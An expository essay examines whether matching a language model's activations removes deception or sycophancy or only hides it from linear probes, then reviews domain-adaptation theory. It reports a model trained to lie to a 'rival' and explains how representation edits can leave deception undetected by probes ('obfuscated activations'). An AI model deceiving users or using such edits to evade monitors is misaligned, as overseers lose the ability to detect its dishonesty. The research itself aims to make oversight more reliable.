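# Does Matching a Model's Internal Representations Change Its Behavior, or Only Hide the Difference from Probes?

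## What does it mean to match representations, and what could go wrong?

Representation matching is a family of techniques for changing how a neural network behaves by changing the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Before a language model produces a word, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations or representations. If the model behaves well on one kind of prompt and badly on another, a developer can edit it or train it further until its activations on the second kind resemble those on the first, in the hope that its behavior on the second kind will improve too.

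Researchers have tried matching representations to reduce several failures, including deception and sycophancy. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained models to produce similar activations for prompts about "you" and prompts about a character named Bob. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter model gave deceptive answers about 17% of the time, down from 73.6%, in a scenario where Bob is a burglar asking which room holds the valuables. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a related method against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

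Researchers also look for warning signs in activations, because a small classifier called a probe can often detect from them whether a reply is deceptive. But making two sets of activations alike may remove the cause of the bad behavior, or it may remove only the signal a probe would use to detect it.

### From text to activations and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what has arrived there. Both modules add their result to the existing vector and overwrite nothing. Leaving out some rescaling steps, as Barez, Wu and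 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey, the activation after layer ℓ is

z_ℓ = z_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(z_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(z_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(z_{ℓ−1})).

This running total is usually called the residual stream. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for every token. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from those scores, appends it, and runs again.

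Cut the stack after any one layer and the network falls into two parts:

x → z = g(x) → y = h(z)

Here x is the prompt, g the layers before the cut, z the activation at the cut, h the remaining layers (the readout) and y the output. Since h is a fixed function, two prompts with exactly the same z get the same y.

That guarantee needs z to include the activations at every token position, because attention in the later layers draws on all of them. Many methods change far fewer activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) copied the last token's activation from a correct prompt into prompts with scrambled examples, after one layer only. In the two tasks they selected, this had less than 2% of the effect of copying at that layer and all later ones.

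Matching every prompt position at a single layer works better, but still incompletely. Irpan and colleagues overwrote a small model's activations on a sycophancy-inducing prompt with its activations on a neutral version of that prompt. The model avoided sycophancy 49% of the time without the edit, 65% when they overwrote only layer 20, and 86% when they overwrote all layers. The single-layer edit probably falls short because the equation y = h(z) covers only one step of generation. Each new token of the reply also passes through the earlier layers, where it can attend to unedited prompt activations.

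### A running example: the ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding it for telling the ally the true value and rewarding it more for telling the rival the opposite value. In the evaluation, the trained model answered falsely on every rival prompt and truthfully on nearly every ally prompt.

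The prompts come in matched pairs that differ in a single word. When the flag is 1, the ally gets "1" and the rival gets "0", although the main experiments use a letter code for these answers. The model already behaves well on the ally prompts (the source), and this good behavior should carry over to the rival prompts (the target).

### What a probe computes

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in z and compares it with a threshold:

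s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b, with an alarm if s > 0.

The weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled activations, while the model stays frozen. The idea dates from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The vector w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far z lies along it, so a linear probe works well when the network encodes the property as a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties take that form but some do not. For example, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

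Training a deception probe requires examples that differ in deception and little else. The recipe that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) builds on gives the model the same factual statement as its own reply under two system prompts, one honest and one dishonest. A logistic regression is trained to predict from the activations which system prompt the model was given. The recipe drops the last five tokens of the reply to keep the probe from relying on whether the finished sentence is true. In one such pair, from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the reply under both prompts stops after "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".

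Probes of this kind can work well. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) used probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments with over 90% accuracy in the best cases, though the probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Probes are most appealing when the transcript doesn't show whether the model is being honest. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes tests in which a hint changes the model's answer and the user then asks whether the answer would have been the same without help, so someone who sees only the conversation can't check the model's reply.

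Probe results are nonetheless hard to interpret, whether the probe succeeds or fails. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that because researchers train the probe separately from the model, its success shows that z contains the information, but not that h uses it. A probe may also fail only because it had the wrong target. Lee and colleagues cite the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear code. Probes for whether it held "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%.

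In the ally-and-rival game, every rival prompt gets a false answer, so a probe trained to separate honest from deceptive replies may have learned only to detect the word "rival". Its accuracy on the game's prompts can't show whether it detects deception or just that word. Jayabahu studies a related problem in probes that decode the secret bit itself. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally prompts ranked the rival prompts almost perfectly backwards, while one trained on both kinds of prompt, with about twice as many examples, ranked them perfectly. The bit was therefore recoverable, but the prompt states it outright, so the second probe may have picked up a leftover copy that the model no longer used.

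### What steering does

Steering edits z while the model runs, then runs h on the edited value. The most common version adds a fixed vector, often the average activation on good prompts minus the average on bad ones. Steering can control the model's output, and it can also test what h uses. If pushing z along some direction reliably changes the output, then h depends on something along that direction.

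Steering can change a model's behavior without closely matching the state that a good prompt would have produced. Shih and colleagues found steering vectors that worked, but they were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of activation in one model and 26 times as long in another. When scaled down to natural size, they did very little. It is therefore important to define what counts as a match.

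### Three meanings of "matching"

Suppose z consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The readout h outputs "1" if z₁ is positive and "0" if it is negative. z₂ encodes the speaker's identity, and the probe raises an alarm when z₂ is above 0.5. The ally prompts sit at (−1, 0) when the flag is 0 and at (1, 0) when it is 1, so the ally always gets the correct answer. The table gives the positions of the two rival prompts before any intervention and after each of three interventions.

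| Intervention on the rival prompts | Flag is 0 | Flag is 1 | Answers to the rival | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | both false | alarm |
| Match each pair | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | both true | silent |
| Match the distribution | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | both false | silent |
| Match this probe's verdict | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) | both false | silent |

Matching each pair means making g(x) the same for a rival prompt and the ally prompt with the same flag. Irpan and colleagues aim for this with Activation Consistency Training, which penalizes the squared distance between a model's activations on a prompt with a misleading cue and on the same prompt without it. The method requires paired prompts, and someone must first decide that both prompts in a pair deserve the same answer.

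Matching the distribution requires only that the rival activations, as a group, be spread out like the ally activations. In the table, both groups now occupy (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If both flag values are equally common, no probe can distinguish an ally activation from a rival one. Yet the rival gets the wrong bit every time, because each rival prompt now has the same activation as the ally prompt with the opposite flag. The two groups match in their marginal distribution, which is the spread of the activations without regard to which answer belongs to which point. An ordinary steering edit produces this outcome by subtracting the difference between the two groups' averages, (0, 1), from each rival activation.

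Distribution matching appeals to developers because it does not require paired prompts. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) reduced toxic output using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences with no correspondence between them. Their method learns to rescale and shift each coordinate until the two groups have similar spreads. A fixed steering vector often fails to match even the spreads, because adding a constant shifts the activations without changing the shape of their distribution. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) illustrates this with plots of real activations. Domain adaptation, which studies how to carry a classifier from one setting to another, has theorems on how much error can remain when the marginal distributions match.

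Matching a probe's output is weaker still. In the last row, z₂ is zero for every prompt, so the original probe can't tell the prompts apart, but a new probe with its weight on z₁ would pick out the point at (3, 0). Real models can have many such other directions. Boxo and Yoo counted between 20 and nearly 100 linear directions that encoded deception, depending on the model.

Defeating all linear probes at once takes more than defeating one, but giving the two groups the same average is enough. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) restates this result and builds on it. For example, the rival points could be at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so that both groups average (0, 0). A linear probe trained by logistic regression would then make the same guess for every point, but a probe that measures distance from the origin would separate the groups perfectly.

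If every pair matches, the distributions match, and if the distributions match, the original probe fails to separate them. The last two rows of the table show that the distributions can match when the pairs do not, and that the original probe can fail to separate distributions that still differ. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) makes a similar distinction in causal inference, between an outcome that stays the same in each individual case and one whose distribution stays the same. Under suitable assumptions, a pattern of statistical independence in the data establishes the distributional property, but no such pattern establishes the case-by-case one.

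### Four possible results

After an intervention on the rival prompts, a developer can check whether the probe still raises an alarm and whether the rival now gets truthful answers.

| | Rival now gets the true bit | Rival still gets the false bit |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe silent** | The repair worked and the probe agrees | The deception continues unseen |
| **Probe still raises an alarm** | The repair worked and the alarm is false | The repair failed, visibly |

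The case in the lower left cell arises if a trace of the word "rival" stays in z after h has stopped depending on it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold such leftovers from earlier processing. A developer who trusted the probe in this case would discard a working repair.

The upper right cell is the dangerous one. Researchers call activations obfuscated when a change in z stops a probe from detecting a behavior that continues. This can happen unintentionally. Singh and colleagues observe that erasing the concept of toxicity from a model's activations may leave the model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, and that it could then produce more toxic text.

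Behavior can also change for the worse, which the table leaves out. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) matched internal states on paired prompts and reduced several failures, including sycophancy. But in a model that produces distressed replies after repeated rejection by the user, all three internal matching methods increased the distress. Training on the model's outputs instead brought it close to zero.

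A developer who watches only the probe cannot tell the two upper cells apart. All three interventions in the two-number example stop the probe from detecting a difference, but only one makes the model give the rival a true answer. We therefore need to know which kinds of match between g(x) on rival prompts and g(x) on ally prompts, combined with which readouts h, lead to the upper left cell, and which only move a model from the lower right cell to the upper right.

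## When do matched features fail to preserve a function?

Suppose an email provider has trained a spam filter on messages that its existing users marked as spam or not spam. Then a new user joins whose mail looks different and who hasn't marked any of it. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner gets labeled examples from the source (here, the existing users) and unlabeled examples from the target (the new user), and must produce a classifier that works on the target.

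A popular approach is to match representations. A function g turns a message x into features z, and a classifier h turns z into a verdict. The learner picks g so that the features have the same distribution for both users' mail, and picks h so that it does well on the labeled mail. This is meant to make h do well on the new user's mail too, since the features of that mail look like the ones h was trained on.

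*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes a short proof that every classifier on a set of features has the same error in the source and target domains if the features have the same distribution in both and each feature value goes with the same labels in both. Together, these conditions determine the joint distribution of features and labels, and a classifier's error depends only on that distribution. Unlabeled target data lets the learner check only the first condition, because checking the second requires target labels.

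### Measuring the distance between domains

To say how far apart two domains are, the theory uses a family H of classifiers, such as all linear rules. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) define the H-divergence between a source distribution D_S and a target distribution D_T as

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 · max over h in H of |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|,

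where P_S(h = 1) is the probability that h outputs 1 on a random source example, and P_T(h = 1) is the same for the target. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) The divergence is 0 if every classifier in H outputs 1 equally often in both domains. It reaches 2 if some classifier in H outputs 1 on the whole of one domain and never on the other.

The divergence depends heavily on H. It is 0 for any pair of domains when H contains only the two constant classifiers, but when H contains every possible classifier, it is 0 only if the two distributions are identical.

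The H-divergence can be estimated without task labels by training a classifier from H to tell source examples (labeled 0) from target examples (labeled 1). If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e), which ranges from 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin flip to 2 when it is perfect. This domain classifier is a probe for which domain an example came from. In the ally-and-rival game, it would predict whether the speaker claims to be the ally or the rival.

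### The bound, term by term

The main theorem compares classifiers with each other, so it needs a slightly different family. Take any two classifiers in H and consider the rule that outputs 1 wherever they disagree. The family of all such disagreement rules is written HΔH. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of h on the source and the target. Leaving out a term that accounts for finite samples, Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every h in H,

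ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T) + λ,

where λ = min over h′ in H of [ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′)].

The source error ε_S(h) can be estimated from labeled source data, and the divergence from unlabeled data in both domains. The remaining term, the best joint error λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. Computing λ would require target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h is wrong on a target example, then either h* is wrong there too, or h and h* disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, this rate exceeds the disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d_{HΔH}. When h and h* disagree on a source example, one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate on the source is at most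 ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

For example, if the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and the best joint error is 3%, the target error is at most 10%. If the best joint error is instead 60%, the bound rises to 67%.

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) presented an earlier version of the theorem and tested it by moving a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, from the Wall Street Journal to biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, a classifier could easily tell the two kinds of text apart (estimated divergence 1.80), and the tagger mislabeled 25.3% of the biomedical words. A random projection down to 200 dimensions cut the divergence to 0.22 but raised the error to 56.1%, because it also discarded much of the information the tagger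 needed even on the Wall Street Journal. A third representation, built from features that behave similarly in both kinds of text, had about the same divergence (0.21), a low loss on the Wall Street Journal, and the lowest error on the biomedical abstracts, 21.6%.

Matching alone was not enough, but matching combined with good source performance worked well. The theorem in that paper applies to a fixed representation, and the paper assumes that λ is small for any reasonable one. It acknowledges that one can construct cases where λ is not small, but describes them as unlikely in realistic problems with a rich enough H.

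### Training features to confuse a domain classifier

If λ really is small and stays small, the obvious plan is to make the other two terms small. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built a method that does this, usually known as DANN. The network has a feature extractor g and a label predictor h, plus a domain classifier c that receives the same features z and guesses which domain they came from. Training looks for a balance point of

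(label loss of h on the source) − α · (loss of c on both domains),

where α sets how much matching counts. The label predictor is trained to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower its own loss. The feature extractor is trained to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain classifier's loss.

A "gradient reversal layer" between g and c implements this. It passes the features through unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass. Ordinary gradient descent then improves the domain classifier while changing the features to increase the classifier's loss.

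The training objective uses the label loss as a proxy for the source error and a high domain loss as a proxy for low divergence, but it has no term for λ. Ganin and colleagues add that, for the guarantee to apply, the domain classifier should be at least as flexible as the label predictor. Otherwise the features could differ between domains in a way that affects the label predictor but that the domain classifier is too simple to detect.

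DANN often works. In a standard test, a classifier is trained with labeled images of handwritten digits (MNIST, the source) and must read the same kind of digits overlaid with random photographs (MNIST-M, the target). *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reports that earlier work had reached just over 55% accuracy on the target after training on the source alone, over 80% when unlabeled target images were added, and over 95% with target labels.

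Matching alone can't be sufficient. If g sends every input to the same point, the features match perfectly but are useless. DANN rules out this g because h could not do well on the source with it. The more interesting case is when the features match perfectly *and* the source error is zero.

### A shift that reverses every answer

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on the number line. Source inputs are spread evenly over (−1, 0) and labeled 1 if x is above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly over (1, 2) and labeled 1 if x is below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A rule that outputs 1 exactly when x lies between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every input correctly in both domains, so the best joint error is 0 if H consists of such interval rules.

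Now match the two domains by sliding them together:

g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 if x > 0.

Source inputs move right by 1 and target inputs move left by 1, so both are now spread evenly over (0, 1). Because the two distributions match exactly, no domain classifier can do better than chance.

But look at what lands where. The source input −0.2 has label 1 and goes to 0.8. The target input 1.8 has label 0 and also goes to 0.8. Likewise −0.8 (label 0) and 1.2 (label 1) both go to 0.2. In general, the right answer for a source feature is 1 when z > 1/2, and the right answer for a target feature is 1 when z < 1/2. Whatever h outputs at a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Since z has the same even spread in both domains,

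ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1 for every classifier h.

This holds for every classifier h, including those much more complex than intervals. If h has no source error, it is therefore wrong on the whole target, and any training that lowers its source error raises its target error by the same amount.

This does not conflict with the bound, as filling in its terms for a classifier that makes no errors on the source shows.

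| | Source error | Half the divergence | Best joint error λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before matching | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | between 0 and ½ |
| After matching | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Before matching, an interval rule that is perfect on the source has to start at −1/2, but the source data don't determine where above 0 it ends. That choice decides its target error, which is never more than ½.)

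The bound equals 1 in both rows, so it guarantees nothing in either. Before matching, the learner could discover this because the large divergence shows up in unlabeled data. After matching, both measurable terms are 0, so the learner cannot detect that the best joint error has risen from 0 to 1.

The errors here come from the choice of map, since another map matches the domains equally well and causes none. It slides the source right by 1 as before, but flips the target with g(x) = 2 − x for x > 0. Both domains again cover (0, 1) evenly, and now the correct label in both is 1 when z > 1/2. Someone with only source labels and unlabeled target inputs can't tell the two maps apart, because both give zero source error and zero divergence.

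Zhao and colleagues describe the result of the slide as conditional shift, a change between domains in the relationship between features and right answers. At z = 0.8, the right answer is always 1 in the source and always 0 in the target. Matching the features created this conflict, which was absent from the original inputs because no x occurs in both domains and one rule covered them all. The same thing happened in the two-number example when an edit matched only the distribution of the rival prompts to that of the ally prompts.

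### Two coordinates that both match

The failure can also arise from a more ordinary choice than the slide. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, the learner only decides which of two variables to keep. Inputs are points in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. In both domains, the correct label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The source covers two opposite quadrants evenly, and the target covers the other two.

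| Quadrant | Domain | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | source | negative | positive | 1 |
| Lower right | source | positive | negative | 0 |
| Upper right | target | positive | positive | 1 |
| Lower left | target | negative | negative | 0 |

In both the source and the target, each coordinate taken alone is spread evenly from −1 to 1, so keeping either one and dropping the other gives a perfect match.

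On the source, the second coordinate is positive exactly when the first is negative, so a rule based on either has zero source error. The rule based on the second coordinate also works on the target. But there the label is 1 when the first coordinate is positive, so the rule that outputs 1 for a negative first coordinate is always wrong. If the learner keeps only the first coordinate, every classifier has a joint error of 1, as with the slide, whereas the best joint error is 0 if it keeps only the second. DANN's objective can't distinguish between the two options because both achieve the lowest possible source error and divergence.

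This example is harder to dismiss than the slide because the labeling rule is the same in both domains, and a representation exists that matches the domains and supports perfect classification. Johansson and colleagues point out that even this strong assumption doesn't make adaptation reliable.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, make the problem disappear with a small change to the target: they move all its points onto the vertical axis. The first coordinate no longer matches, because it is always 0 in the target but spread out in the source. Only the second coordinate matches, so a method that looks for a match finds the right one. They think DANN succeeds on MNIST-M for the same reason. Changing the background leaves the shape of the digit as the only useful signal that both domains share, so the features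 that can be matched also give the right label. This seems to me a plausible explanation of why matching does well on some benchmarks, but it depends on the data containing no wrong feature that matches just as well.

### Why λ is not a constant

Both counterexamples work because λ depends on the representation, whereas the usual argument for matching treats λ as fixed and minimizes only the other two terms of the bound. Once the learner commits to a representation g, λ is the lowest joint error among classifiers that work from g(x), which are only some of the classifiers available before. The minimum over a smaller family can't be lower, so λ can only stay the same or rise. The divergence is a maximum over a family that has also shrunk, so it can only stay the same or fall. Johansson and colleagues state this as a proposition. Choosing g can therefore lower the divergence that the learner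 tracks while raising λ, which the learner does not measure.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) make a similar objection in an appendix to *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They write that λ is "often disregarded as a constant" although it depends on the representation, so training has to trade off three quantities, not two. In their example of a failure, label frequencies change, and exact matching forces errors even though no labels are reversed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, also warns that adversarial matching can lower the divergence while raising λ when no representation keeps the label information and drops the domain information.

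### Two repaired bounds

If λ hides the problem, one remedy is to replace it with a term that names the cause. Let f_S and f_T be the labeling functions of the two domains, the rules that give the right answer for each feature value in the source and in the target. For yes-or-no labels, the bound of Zhao and colleagues amounts to

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_{HΔH}(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}.

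E_S|f_S − f_T| is how often the two labeling functions disagree on source features, and E_T|f_S − f_T| is how often they disagree on target features. Both values are 1 after the slide, because the functions disagree everywhere, and 0 after the flip, because they agree everywhere. If the labeling functions agree on the features, a small source error and a small divergence guarantee a small target error.

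The theorem requires f_S and f_T to belong to H, but its statement omits this condition. Without it, the divergence may not account for disagreements between a classifier and the labeling functions. For example, suppose H contains only the two constant classifiers, and a single rule labels every source input 0 and every target input 1. The divergence is 0, the labeling functions agree, and the classifier that always outputs 0 has no source error, but its target error is 1.

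With the condition in place, the new bound is never tighter than the old one, although the paper suggests that it sometimes is. The source labeling function f_S is then a candidate for the best joint classifier. It makes no errors on the source, and its target error is E_T|f_S − f_T|, so λ can't be larger than that. The same argument with f_T shows that λ can't be larger than the other term in the minimum, E_S|f_S − f_T|. The new bound is still useful as an explanation, because it shows that each feature value has to *mean* the same thing in both domains, while a large λ only shows that no classifier does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues had already begun their 2010 paper with a similar bound that used a stricter distance between distributions. They set the labeling term aside because they expected it to be small in practice.

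Johansson and colleagues instead assume that each original input has the same label probabilities in both domains, and ask what the representation loses. This assumption, known as covariate shift, is common; *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) also gives the source and target the same labeling rule. But the assumption can hold for inputs and fail for features. When g sends several inputs to the same z, the label probabilities at z are an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is in the domain, so they can differ between domains if the weights do.

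For error rates, their bound has this form:

target error ≤ reweighted source error + uncovered target mass + η.

The reweighted source error counts source mistakes more heavily at feature values that are more common in the target. The uncovered target mass is the extra probability that the target puts on regions where source examples are rarer than a chosen threshold. The learner can estimate both of these. The last term, η, is the average, over target features, of

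(error of h at z with target labels) − (error of h at z with source labels).

Computing η requires target labels, and the paper marks it "unobservable" in the formula. In the two-coordinate example, a rule that uses the first coordinate and classifies the source perfectly has zero reweighted source error and no uncovered target mass. But its prediction at every z agrees with the source label and disagrees with the target label, so η = 1. For the second coordinate, η = 0.

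η vanishes when g is invertible, meaning that x can be recovered exactly from z. No two inputs are then merged, so the label probabilities at z are simply those of the one input behind it, and these are the same in both domains by assumption. Keeping one coordinate of two is not invertible. Neither is the slide, since −0.2 and 1.8 both go to 0.8.

Requiring g to be invertible rules out much of what matching is supposed to achieve. If no input occurs in both domains, an invertible g can't give them any features in common, so the uncovered target mass stays at its maximum. In the number-line example, leaving the inputs alone gives an uncovered mass of 1 and η = 0, while the slide gives an uncovered mass of 0 and η = 1 for a source-perfect rule. Matching can still succeed when g isn't invertible. The flip also merges inputs, such as −0.2 and 1.2, but only those with the same label, so η is 0.

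The paper suggests keeping g close to invertible, for example by also training the network to reconstruct x from z. It conjectures, without proof, that η tends to be larger for less invertible representations under suitable smoothness assumptions. It also argues that exact matching is often stricter than necessary. If the source already covers everything that occurs in the target, reweighting can correct for differences in frequency, so there is no reason to force the two distributions to be equal.

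These results are all upper bounds, so they may exaggerate the danger. Wu and colleagues give an exact equation. For the best source-trained predictor on a given representation, measured by cross-entropy loss, the target loss equals the source loss plus two terms. The first comes from differences in the labels at each feature value, and the second from differences in how common the feature values are. DANN tries to reduce the second term. In the two-coordinate example, that term is already zero for the bad representation, so the entire failure comes from the labels.

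### Why unlabeled target data can't help

Unlimited unlabeled target inputs would not help the learner in either example. If the right label in the two-coordinate example were instead 1 when the *first* coordinate is negative, the source inputs, source labels and target inputs would all stay the same, but every target label would flip. The first coordinate would then be the right one to keep, and a rule based on the second would be wrong on the whole target.

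A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same classifier (or, if it is randomized, the same distribution of classifiers). At each target point, that classifier is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its target errors in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A better algorithm or distance measure wouldn't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works.

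*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turns this kind of argument into a general result. In its simplest construction, source and target points alternate along a line. The source points all have label 0, while the target points either all have label 0 or all have label 1. The points are so close together that threshold rules can barely tell the domains apart, and the divergence can be made as small as one likes. Covariate shift holds under either labeling because no point belongs to both domains. Yet for any learner, one of the two labelings leads to a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½, however much data the learner gets.

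They also prove that a low best joint error together with covariate shift isn't enough either if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a low best joint error are enough together, and a learner can then succeed just by minimizing its source error. However, the best joint error depends on the target labels.

These theorems describe the worst case, and real problems are usually easier. Real spam data, for example, is unlikely to consist of alternating points with opposite labels. But the theorems show that a guarantee requires assumptions about how the target labels relate to the source, in addition to the data. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) makes such assumptions. It notes that the target distribution may not be identifiable from source labels and unlabeled target inputs, then proves that it is identifiable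 if the inputs in each class change between domains only in certain restricted ways. Anyone using this result needs a reason to believe those restrictions hold.

The other option is to get more labels. Arjovsky and colleagues use labeled data from several environments. Their example is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand on green pasture. If 80% of the cows are on pasture in one collection of photographs and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies, which is a reason not to rely on it. They look for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, rather than features with the same distribution everywhere. This targets conditional shift directly, and is possible only because the labels in each environment show what the features mean there. It guarantees nothing about a new environment in which that meaning changes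 again.

Even a few labels from the target can be more useful than any amount of unlabeled data. In the number-line example, one labeled target point is enough to distinguish the slide from the flip, unless it falls exactly on the boundary. In the two-coordinate example, one is enough to determine which coordinate to keep. Real problems have many more candidate representations, so one label won't be enough to choose among them, but each label provides information that a comparison of feature distributions can't. In the ally-and-rival game, these labels are easy to get because the experimenter sets the flag and can check whether the rival gets the true value.

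## When does matching itself force mistakes?

In both counterexamples, some map matched the two domains without causing errors, but the learner had no way to identify it. If "yes" is the right answer more often in one domain than in the other, every exact match causes errors. Researchers call such a difference label shift. *CASUAL* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease that may be more common at one hospital than at another even though its symptoms are the same at both.

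*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cats and dogs to explain the problem. Half of the source photographs show dogs, but only a quarter of the target photographs do. If the features match exactly across the two domains, any classifier that uses them must answer "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that is right about every source photograph answers "dog" half the time, so it is wrong about at least a quarter of the target photographs.

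### The lower bound

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result using the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q, let M be their average, which gives each outcome v the probability ½P(v) + ½Q(v). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) log₂[P(v)/M(v)] + ½ Σ Q(v) log₂[Q(v)/M(v)],

and the distance d_JS is its square root. Both are 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

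Suppose someone flips a fair coin, draws an outcome from P on heads or from Q on tails, and shows you only the outcome. The divergence D_JS is the average number of bits that the outcome reveals about the coin flip. The theorem uses the square root of D_JS because it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to Q is never more than the distance from P to a third distribution plus the distance from that distribution to Q.

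Write Y_S and Y_T for the distributions of right answers in the source and target, and Z_S and Z_T for the distributions of features. If the answers are at least as far apart as the features, then for every classifier h,

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]².

The proof also uses the distributions of the answers that h actually gives, Ŷ_S and Ŷ_T.

1. The classifier computes its answers from the features, so the answers can't reveal more about the domain than the features do. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T).
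2. In each domain, the share of "yes" answers differs from the share of cases where "yes" is right by at most the error rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than this difference, so d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) ≤ √ε_S and d_JS(Y_T, Ŷ_T) ≤ √ε_T.
3. Going from Y_S to Ŷ_S, then to Ŷ_T and then to Y_T is at least as long as going directly. Hence d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ √ε_S + d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_T.
4. Subtracting the feature distance from both sides leaves a lower bound on √ε_S + √ε_T. This sum is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), and squaring gives the theorem.

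The proof doesn't depend on how g or h were trained. It also works if the source and target pass through different maps, so it covers an edit that changes only the rival's prompts. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to more than two possible answers.

### How many mistakes?

Suppose "yes" is the right answer for half of the source and a tenth of the target, and the features match exactly. The divergence between the two answer distributions is about 0.147, so the theorem puts the joint error at 0.07 or more. (If the source error is zero, step 4 is unnecessary, and step 3 puts the target error at 0.147 or more.)

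Counting errors directly gives a much higher lower bound. Because the features match, the classifier outputs "yes" at the same rate r in both domains. Its source error is at least |0.5 − r| and its target error is at least |r − 0.1|, which add up to at least 0.4 for any r. A classifier with r = 0.5 could be perfect on the source and wrong on 40% of the target, while one with r = 0.3 could be wrong on 20% of each.

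Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this stronger result for groups of people instead of domains. They also cover inexact matching. Their bound uses the total variation distance, which is half the H-divergence when H contains every possible classifier:

joint error ≥ (gap between the two rates at which "yes" is right) − (total variation distance between the features).

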